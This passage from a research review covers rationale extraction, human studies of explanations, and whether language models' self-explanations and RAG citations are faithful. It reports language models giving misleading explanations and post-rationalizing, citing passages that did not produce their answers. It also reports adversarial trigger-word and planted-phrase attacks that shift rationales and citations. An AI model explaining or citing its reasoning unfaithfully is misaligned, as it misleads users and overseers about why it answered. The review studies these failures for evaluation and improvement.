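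One study compared full-text BERT with Sparse IB and another select-then-predict model on five datasets. These two models selected whole sentences on FEVER, MultiRC and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs), and words on beer and hotel reviews. When misleading sentences were added, the select-then-predict models in many cases lost less than 10% of their performance, while full-text models lost 11% to 27%. This practical advantage of selection partly offsets its lower accuracy on normal text.

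The protection works only if the selector leaves out the inserted sentence, and whether it did varied with the sentence's wording and position in the document. Accuracy dropped 4 to 10 points more for models trained with marked evidence than for those trained without it. One possible reason is that marked sentences usually share words with the claim, so a selector trained on them may learn to look for shared words, which the misleading sentence also has. Adding artificial examples of rationales to the training data improved performance on the altered texts by up to 4.9%.

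Chen and colleagues wrote their misleading sentences without reference to any particular model. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) used a stronger attack, which searches for combinations of trigger words that change a model's rationale but not its label. The attack often made the models select meaningless or spurious text. On Movies and MultiRC, training the models to keep their predictions stable under attack did not make their rationales significantly more stable.

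### Training the selector to pass the tests

Instead of testing a finished selector, a developer can build the tests into its training. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, did this with a BERT model that selects any number of sentences. It learns from labels and marked evidence, and three further objectives can be added:

- Faithfulness rewards the model if its label stays the same with only the selected sentences and changes with only the unselected ones.
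- Data consistency hides a few random words and penalises the model if its sentence scores change.
- Confidence indication requires that the sentence scores allow a good estimate of how confident the model is in its label.

This model encodes the whole document before it scores the sentences, unlike a true select-then-predict model, so its label can depend on unselected text. Tests are needed to measure how much it does.

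Data consistency addresses, for whole sentences, the instability that Zheng and colleagues found. When the program hid random words, data consistency reduced the average change in the sentence scores by 30% on FEVER, 62% on MultiRC and 26% on Movies. It also raised label F1 from 87.4 to 90.0 on Movies, but by less than a point on the other two datasets. Agreement with the marked sentences improved on all three, by at most 1.1 points.

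The faithfulness objective had mixed results. The table shows how often the model gave the same label after part of the document was removed.

| Dataset | Selected sentences only: before → after | Unselected sentences only: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 85.1% → 97.4% | 85.1% → 83.6% |
| MultiRC | 81.7% → 82.3% | 69.2% → 67.0% |
| Movies | 94.8% → 96.6% | 92.2% → 91.3% |

On FEVER, this training made the selected sentences a much better basis for the label, but the model still gave the same label in 83.6% of cases without any of them. This is probably partly because other sentences contain the same evidence, and partly because the model can often predict the label from the claim alone. Atanasova and colleagues tested the model trained without the extra objectives on incomplete inputs. With only the FEVER claims, its F1 was still 75.6, compared with 89.3 with the documents. On MultiRC,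 its F1 was 59.4 with only the question and proposed answer, compared with 71.0 with the passage.

They argue that the extra objectives make the model rely more on the document, because its scores fell when it saw only the claim. With data consistency, F1 on FEVER claims alone dropped from 75.6 to 68.2, but accuracy hardly changed, from 75.7% to 75.6%, so the evidence is weak. The symmetric version of FEVER would be a more direct test.

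None of the three objectives can replace marked evidence. Without it, agreement with the marked sentences on FEVER fell from an F1 of 93.9 to 56.1, and the extra objectives raised it to 57.5 at best. On Movies, they raised it from 50.0 to 64.6, but the model with marked evidence reached 73.8. Atanasova and colleagues suspect this is because their model encodes the document as a whole, so every sentence's vector contains information from the others and all sentences seem about equally important. Glockner and colleagues' model, which encodes each sentence separately, reached 79.7 on FEVER without marked evidence, but it did worse than Atanasova and colleagues' model on MultiRC and Movies.

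## Studies of people reading rationales and word heatmaps

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still mislead readers about it. To study this, researchers show people a rationale or a heatmap (a text in which darker shading marks higher word scores) and give them a task, such as labelling the text, predicting the model's output or deciding whether to follow its advice.

### Labelling a text from an extract

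Jain and colleagues had people do the task of FRESH's predictor. They took 100 test cases each from Movies and MultiRC and showed only the extracts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Three workers labelled each extract and rated how easy it was to read, from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy). For comparison, workers also saw extracts chosen by human annotators, by Lei and colleagues' model or at random. The table shows how often the majority of the three workers chose the correct label, and the average readability rating.

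| Extract | Movies: correct | Movies: readability | MultiRC: correct | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 3.8 | 87% | 4.2 |
| Random, one span | 84% | 3.8 | 65% | 3.5 |
| Random, scattered words | 65% | 2.1 | 58% | 2.4 |
| Lei and colleagues, one span | 88% | 4.2 | 57% | 3.6 |
| Lei and colleagues, scattered words | 84% | 2.9 | 66% | 2.2 |
| FRESH, one span | 92% | 3.9 | 69% | 3.7 |
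| FRESH, scattered words | 87% | 3.6 | 65% | 2.5 |

On Movies, workers labeled 84% of reviews correctly from a random span, because 30% of a review is more than 200 words. Using the spans FRESH chose added eight points. On MultiRC it added only four, which could be chance with 100 cases. Workers could do the MultiRC task, since they got 87% right with human-marked evidence, so the models' extracts must often have lacked that evidence.

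In every comparison, workers found single spans easier to read than scattered words. This gives some support for selecting whole sentences, although the spans didn't follow sentence boundaries. But more readable extracts weren't always more useful. On Movies, the spans from Lei and colleagues' model were the most readable, yet workers labelled 11% fewer reviews correctly with them than with the human-marked text. On MultiRC, workers did worse with that model's spans than with its scattered words.

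Jain and colleagues compared the workers' answers with the correct labels, not with the models' predictions, so the study shows whether an extract contains enough information for the task but not whether the workers understood the models. They also had no condition in which workers saw the full text or a heatmap.

### Whether shorter is better

Many select-then-predict models penalize long rationales, on the assumption that readers prefer short ones. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption with LimitedInk, a model that can extract any chosen share of a text. 110 Mechanical Turk workers guessed whether film reviews were positive or negative from 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the words. Ellipses of random length replaced the rest so that workers couldn't tell how long a review was. No worker saw the same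 review twice. The control was random text of the same length.

When workers saw 10% of a review's words, they were right 61% of the time with the model's rationales and 63% with random text. The paper's significance test compares how often workers answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right, so the two-point gap is better read as no difference than as a disadvantage for the model's rationales. With 40% of the words, the model's rationales were clearly more useful. The workers' F1 was 0.80 for negative reviews and 0.81 for positive ones, against 0.70 and 0.71 with random text. Making the rationales longer than that helped little.

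Shen and colleagues note that most earlier work extracted 10–30% of these reviews. Sparse IB is an exception, keeping 40% of the sentences. LimitedInk's 40% figure may not apply to sentence-level rationales, because LimitedInk selects words. In one of the paper's examples, a selector that judges words separately keeps "life affirming" but drops the "not" before it, which a whole sentence would include. The best length must also depend on the task, since one sentence is enough to judge almost any FEVER claim.

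LimitedInk had labelled all 100 reviews in the study correctly, so the results don't show whether a longer rationale would help a reader notice a mistake.

### Misreading the shading

People can misread even a perfectly accurate heatmap. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English review sentences with shaded words. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model. The shading was random, so it was unrelated to a word's length or meaning. Any effect of these features on the ratings therefore had to come from the readers.

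Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so participants broadly read the heatmaps as intended. But at the same shade, they rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters. Schuff and colleagues suspect this is because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Participants also gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings, and lower ratings to words in longer sentences.

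One participant gave a full stop shaded red a rating of only 3, explaining that they didn't see why it would be important. Dismissing the shading is a serious problem for anyone who uses a heatmap to find errors. If a model has learned to classify reviews by their punctuation, the developer needs to believe the shading on the full stop to discover this.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers on a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people who saw English reviews with scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The effect of positive or negative meaning appeared only in the original study, so it is less certain. According to the title of a later paper, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), the words next to a shaded word also affect how people interpret the shading.

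The third study also compared ways of displaying the scores. When each word's score was shown as a bar separate from the text, the effect of word length disappeared, but most of the other distortions remained. In another version, Schuff and colleagues adjusted the colours to offset the misreadings they expected. This stopped the ratings from drifting over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

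A selected sentence has no color shades to misjudge, but a reader can still assume that the model processed it as a person would. For example, a reader shown "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" would probably not suspect that the word "horror" determined the label.

### Predicting the model's output

An explanation that helps people understand a model should make them better at predicting what it will do. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The models classified single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and people's incomes as above or below $50,000.

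Hase and Bansal ran two tests. In one, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the output for the new cases again. In the other, students saw an input, the model's output and a slightly altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of the model's right and wrong predictions, so students couldn't succeed by always giving the correct label.

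On the film reviews, students predicted the model's response correctly about 63% of the time before they saw explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11. None of the other four methods had a significant effect on text either. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points. One possible reason for the difference is that every income record has the same fields, so what students learn from one explanation applies to the next. The weight of a word in one review may not help much in predicting the model's response to another.

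An example from the study shows how word scores can fail. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", and the model labelled it negative. LIME had listed all three original words, but with weights too small for a reader to expect the replacements to matter. Students who had seen an explanation from one of the methods gave 13 answers, and only 7 were right.

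Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. For text, LIME had the highest average, 4.8, although it had hardly helped them. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students did better on the cases whose explanations they rated highly. With so few participants, they couldn't rule out a modest link, but the result is a reason not to choose an explanation method by asking users which one they like.

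The study didn't include a select-then-predict model. The students in Zheng and colleagues' study did work with such models, but they were hardly better than chance at predicting changes in the rationales. So there is no good evidence that either kind of explanation helps users predict what a text model will do.

### Accepting advice, right or wrong

Users often need to decide whether to accept a model's answer. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped with this, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models in those studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with help, while the model alone was 87% accurate. Participants would have done better by always accepting its answer, so the study couldn't show whether explanations help people catch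 errors.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, about 100 in each condition. In two of the three tasks, participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative. The model was 84% accurate on these reviews. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw highlighted text. Participants received a bonus for accuracy and learned after each review whether they were right.

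On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the model's answer and confidence. When LIME also highlighted phrases that supported the answer, they were 88% accurate, which is not a significant difference. The highlights led people to accept the model's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the average barely changed.

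Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw the highlights did about 5% better than those who saw only the model's answer and confidence. Most people could recognise these mistakes without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that noticing these mistakes led participants to rely less on the model.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both labels when the model's confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with the model's uncertain answers, but it didn't significantly improve their final decisions. Users who doubt a wrong answer still have to find the right one.

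One comparison in this study comes close to testing sentences against words. Instead of LIME's scattered phrases, some participants saw a single passage, such as a whole sentence, that one of the researchers had chosen as convincing evidence for a label. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions on either kind of review. But the comparison changes both the form of the highlight and who chose it. Participants also tended to rate the researcher's passages as more useful, though these had no connection with the model's reasons, so people can evidently find a fluent sentence useful even when it is not faithful.

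None of these studies compares sentences from a select-then-predict model directly with word scores. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2022, and later research may have made that comparison.

### What readers add to the guarantee

The guarantee of a select-then-predict model covers only what text the predictor received. Readers usually want to know more, and they fill in the rest themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg draw on social science to distinguish two parts of an explanation. Causal attribution identifies the steps that led to a decision, and social attribution assigns them a purpose, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". A reader who sees "Crawford married four times" beside the label SUPPORTS may suppose that the model summarised the extract and then judged the summary, or that it reached a decision and then looked for a sentence to justify it. The guarantee doesn't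 establish either account.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to do. Jacovi and Goldberg describe three uses:

- A developer who is debugging a model wants to know whether it selected the wrong text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right text. The guarantee helps here.
- A person disputing a decision can argue that the selected sentence doesn't justify it, or that the model ignored an important passage. The second argument requires access to the whole document.
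- A user who wants advice doesn't know the right answer and may trust the model more if the selected sentence looks relevant.

The third use is the riskiest. A FEVER model can rely on the wording of the claim and still display a sentence that looks like a reason to accept its answer. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that many users would then accept the answer.

Glockner and colleagues advise showing the selected sentence in its context, which lets such users check the answer. For example, if a model selects praise for the actors from a negative film review, a reader who can see the whole review can still find the critic's verdict.

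This works only if people read past the highlight. Bansal and colleagues describe a review with a positive first sentence and a negative ending, and warn that readers could easily stop after the first sentence if nothing else is highlighted. Context can also lead readers to overestimate how much information the model had. A reader who learns from the previous sentence that "her" means Crawford may assume that the model used that sentence too, although Glockner and colleagues' model processes each sentence separately. An interface could reduce this risk by greying out text that the predictor didn't receive, but none of these studies tested such a display.

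## Large language models that quote or cite their evidence

Users of current language models can ask for evidence in a prompt, without training a selector or computing gradients. Given the Crawford extract and the claim about her marriages, a model might answer SUPPORTS and quote "Crawford married four times". This looks like the output of a select-then-predict model, but whether it comes with the same guarantee depends on what text the model could use when it produced the answer.

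### Four ways to get evidence from a language model

The simplest way to get a language model to cite its evidence is to ask it, after it has answered, which words or sentences support the answer. Its reply is called a self-explanation. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it, so a citation written after the answer can't have influenced the answer. The model may still cite the text that influenced its answer, but it could also reread the input and pick whatever fits.

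A model can also output sentence markers together with its answer. FiD-Ex, an early example from 2021, puts a numbered marker in front of each sentence and is trained to generate the answer along with the markers of the supporting sentences. This prevents misquotation, because a program can look up each cited sentence and display its exact words. Assistants that attach numbered citations to their answers work in much the same way. But the model still processes the whole text, so its answer can depend on sentences it doesn't cite, even if it outputs the markers before the answer.

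ContextCite, a method from 2024, doesn't rely on the model's own account. Like LIME, it deletes random parts of the text, in this case whole sentences, and fits a linear model to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ wᵢzᵢ

Here p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, zᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the sentence's score. Suppose only one sentence in an extract gives the number of marriages, and p is 0.98 with it and 0.60 without it. The left-hand side is then 3.9 with the sentence and 0.4 without it, so the score is 3.5. If the model could have answered from what it learned in training, p might still be 0.97 without the sentence, and the score would be only 0.4. A user can therefore learn from a low score that the sentence hardly mattered, which a citation can't show. But ContextCite is a post-hoc attribution method, so it doesn't restrict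 what the model used.

Only one of the four arrangements restricts the prediction, and it uses two separate calls. The first call receives the document and the question and returns sentence numbers. A program copies those sentences from the document and sends them, with the question, to a second call that has no access to the first. The user sees the second call's answer.

A general-purpose language model can serve as a select-then-predict model if one call selects sentences from the document and a second call answers from those sentences alone. Information from the rest of the document can easily reach the second call if it also receives the first call's draft answer or reasoning, or if the first call paraphrases the evidence instead of copying it. Even without such leaks, the first call may select sentences to fit an answer the model has already reached.

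### Asking a model which words mattered

*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) tests the simplest arrangement on four open models: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mixtral. In one task, the models labelled sentences from English, Danish and Italian film reviews as positive or negative. In the other, they decided whether a news article contained evidence of a given sign of forced labour, such as excessive overtime. If a model answered correctly, a second prompt asked for the words or passages that supported its answer. The study therefore can't show how models explain wrong answers, for which users most need a faithful explanation.

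Without a limit, a model returned about 80% of the words in a film review, whereas people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle therefore told the models the maximum number of words to return for each review. Mistral still exceeded the limit about a third of the time.

For comparison, they computed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a post-hoc attribution method. LRP starts with the answer's score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the values that contributed to it, until every input token has a share. They kept as many of the highest-scoring tokens as people had marked.

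They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each mark 30% of the words at random, they will agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of them. An observed agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52. On the English reviews, kappa between the words chosen by the models and those chosen by people was 0.53 to 0.60 for three of the models and 0.32 to 0.35 for Mixtral. On the news articles, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and the sign of forced labour. The words LRP selected matched people's choices little better than chance on either task.

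These figures measure plausibility. To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the chosen words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Overall, it fell by about the same amount whether the words were chosen by the models, by LRP or by people, though the order varied by task and model. Masking the words LRP chose had a limited effect partly because LRP often gave its highest scores to the instructions in the prompt, such as the definition of forced labour, rather than to the text under review.

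Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations are good explanations for text classification, but the human result suggests a more cautious reading. The annotators knew nothing about these models, yet the words they chose did as well on the masking test as the words the models chose. Anyone who can recognise the important words in a review can evidently do well on the test, so a good score doesn't show that a model has any special knowledge of how it reached its answer.

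A later version of the paper replaces Llama 2 and Mixtral with Gemma 3 and Qwen3. It also adds 102 claims about climate change, each with five sentences from Wikipedia, in which three annotators marked the relevant words. Their agreement averaged a kappa of only 0.36, so a model that reaches 0.4 on such a task agrees with people about as well as they agree among themselves. In this version, masking the first few words lowered the probability more when the models had chosen them than when LRP had. But the words in self-explanations aren't ranked, so Brandl and Eberle ordered them by their measured effect, which favours self-explanations in this comparison. Masking the words in random order had less effect. The masking test leaves out the climate claims, the task closest to checking a claim against sentences.

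### Whether the cited passage was the one used

Many assistants first retrieve passages from a collection and then write an answer that cites them, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that says so. The user sees the same output wherever the answer came from, but the citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the passage. If the model answered from memory and then looked for a matching passage, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

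Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so the sources can't have contributed to the answer. Wallat and colleagues chose a system with a better chance of being faithful, Command R+. Cohere trained this 104-billion-parameter model to answer from retrieved passages, but it still writes an answer without citations first and then a version with them.

Researchers asked Command R+ real search questions with five passages each and selected short cited phrases from its answers, usually two to four tokens long. They then added each phrase to the end of a different passage and ran the model again. A phrase like "Emperor penguin" doesn't indicate which penguin is the largest, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if that passage was random and in 57%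 if it was relevant but not cited in the first answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

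They also tested three search agents trained from the same model using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. The table shows how often a citation moved to a relevant passage that the first answer hadn't cited for that sentence.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
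| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training for correct answers did not make the citations more reliable. The study was only large enough to detect a change of about seven points or more, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The only significant difference was that R-Search did worse than the original model on RAGTruth. All the models received the same five passages, though, and the agents might cite differently when they can search for themselves, as they did in training.

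Khan and Bhuyan's main addition is a control run without the planted words. Its importance is clearest when the answer already cites the altered passage for another sentence. If a study counts any citation of that passage, the rate is 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them, because the passage was chosen for being cited. If the study counts only citations for the sentence that supplied the planted words, the rate is 11% to 20% with them and almost zero without them.

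This control doesn't explain why the rates are so much lower than the 57% for Command R+, since a relevant passage without a citation starts from zero anyway. The citation format may explain part of the difference. Command R+ can cite several passages for one statement, so it can add the altered passage and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so their model had to drop the better source to cite the altered one. Wallat and colleagues also used a different model and counted only runs in which the old statement reappeared.

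Both studies show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but they don't show where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan concede that the planted words are in the altered passage, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They haven't checked by hand how often this explanation is correct. Neither study tested the models on the same questions without passages, which would have shown which answers they could give from memory.

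Researchers might learn more by looking inside the network. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes. The aim is to find which parts of the network influence citations and whether they respond to a passage's content or to shallow cues, such as a name that also occurs in the question. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial assistants don't have.

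### Three views of self-explanations in 2026

If a model's explanation of its answer is only a plausible story, any other capable model should be able to write an equally useful one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Most questions listed a person's features, such as a patient's age, sex and blood pressure, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement. After the model answered and explained its answer, five other language models predicted its answer to a case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it.

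The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. The 18 models had gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer were less useful, even when those models were stronger. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the masking test provides, because it compares a model's explanation of its own answer with another model's explanation. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors got the answer wrong when given the explanation.

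It is unclear how far this result applies to extracted evidence. The explanations were free text, which can state a rule such as "older patients are at higher risk". An extract can only repeat input text such as "between 40 and 50 years old", which suggests age mattered but not in which direction. In addition, the predictors were language models, which may use explanations better than the students in Hase and Bansal's study did.

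Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that existing tests of faithfulness suit self-explanations at all. Their objections bear directly on tests that mask or remove the quoted text:

- A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the missing text.
- Even removing a comma can change an answer, so a small edit isn't necessarily a small change for the model.
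- A model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still predict a sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses one.

Researchers can address the first two objections by repeating each run and comparing the effect of removing the quoted sentence with that of removing a random one. The third describes a possible result of the test more than a flaw in it. If a model quotes a sentence as its reason and gives the same answer without it, the quotation may well be unfaithful, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves point out. Mayne and colleagues avoid damaged text by using real cases, but they collected only one answer per case, so random variation still affects their results.

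Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer that people treat self-explanations as arguments to examine rather than as reports of how a model reached its answer. This approach suits quotations well, as long as nobody presents them as the model's reasons, because a doctor can check whether a quoted sentence supports a diagnosis without knowing whether the model used it.

A third group tries to make the reports more accurate. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word or phrase into a question and see whether the answer changes. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. Inserting "secretly" changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take credit, so a faithful explanation should mention that word. The training rewards the model for mentioning an insertion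 that changed its answer, or for leaving out one that didn't.

They measure the correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the model mentions it. If 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 40 of these and 10 of the others, the correlation is 0.6. Before training, the correlation was near zero for both models tested, each with about eight billion parameters. After training, it reached 0.664, and it was as high as 0.691 on kinds of questions not in the training data. A model trained on one kind of insertion mostly failed to report another kind, so the training doesn't seem to teach a general ability to report influences.

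Cheah and colleagues also trained models just to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. The models learned this about equally well but still didn't mention the influential words in their explanations, so being able to detect an influence is evidently not enough to make a model disclose it.

Developers could train citations in a similar way. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing a model whenever its citation moves to a passage with planted words. Developers could also reward a model for citing a sentence only if removing that sentence changes the answer. But when evidence is redundant, as with the two sentences about Crawford's marriages, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the model would learn to cite neither. However well the training works, a model that reads the whole document can still use text it doesn't cite.

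### Two calls and the problem of memory

Splitting the task into two calls removes that last problem, but the second call can still draw on everything the model learned in training. Joan Crawford is famous, so a large model may have learned how often she married. If so, it would answer SUPPORTS regardless of which sentence the first call had chosen. That sentence would contribute nothing to the answer, even though it was the only text from the document that the second call received.

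A question-only run tests whether the model needed the sentence to reach its answer. The program sends the claim to the model a third time, without any sentences, and compares the answers. If the model answers SUPPORTS with the sentence but REFUTES or guesses at random without it, the answer depended on the sentence. If it answers SUPPORTS both times, it didn't need the sentence. It may have already known the answer or guessed it from the wording of the claim, which even BERT can often do on FEVER. Because answers vary from run to run, the comparison should use probabilities or several runs.

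The wording of the prompt matters too. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer, and the models did so for 15% to 52% of questions. Given the same instruction but no passages, a model might always decline, even if it would answer from memory once it had something to cite. A question-only run should therefore ask for the model's best answer. A second check is to keep the original prompt and replace the chosen sentences with irrelevant ones from the same document.

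A model that gives the same answer with and without the sentence may still have used it when it was there. Changing the sentence is a stronger test. Wallat and colleagues suggest that after a change to the relevant information in a cited document, a faithful system should either change its statement or reach it another way, for instance from other evidence. If the sentence is changed to "Crawford married three times", a model with the full extract could still answer SUPPORTS because the other sentence lists four marriages. In the second of two calls, the model sees only the changed sentence, so if it still answers SUPPORTS, it is relying on memory or on the claim itself.

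Memory also distorts comparisons of accuracy. Imagine a model that answers 88% of questions correctly with full documents and 85% with selected sentences only. The loss is three points in either of these cases:

| | Question only | Selected sentences | Full document | Share of the document's benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the document | 60% | 85% | 88% | 25 of 28 points |
| Model mostly relies on memory | 84% | 85% | 88% | 1 of 4 points |

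In the first case, the selector finds most of what the predictor needs. In the second, it finds little, and the small loss mainly shows that the questions were easy without a document. Old public datasets and texts about famous people are therefore poor choices for measuring how much selection reduces a current model's performance. Recent or private documents are better.

The overdose study by Gupta and colleagues comes close to such a measurement, since a model is unlikely to have memorised an investigator's report on a particular death. Selecting sentences reduced performance only slightly in that study, but both the selector and the predictors had special training. Performance could drop more when a general-purpose model chooses its own sentences without that training.

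A program can limit the loss by allowing the second call to return "insufficient evidence". The first call can then select more sentences, and the new answer will still depend on no other text from the document. If the program instead gives the second call the full document, it should tell the user that this guarantee no longer holds.
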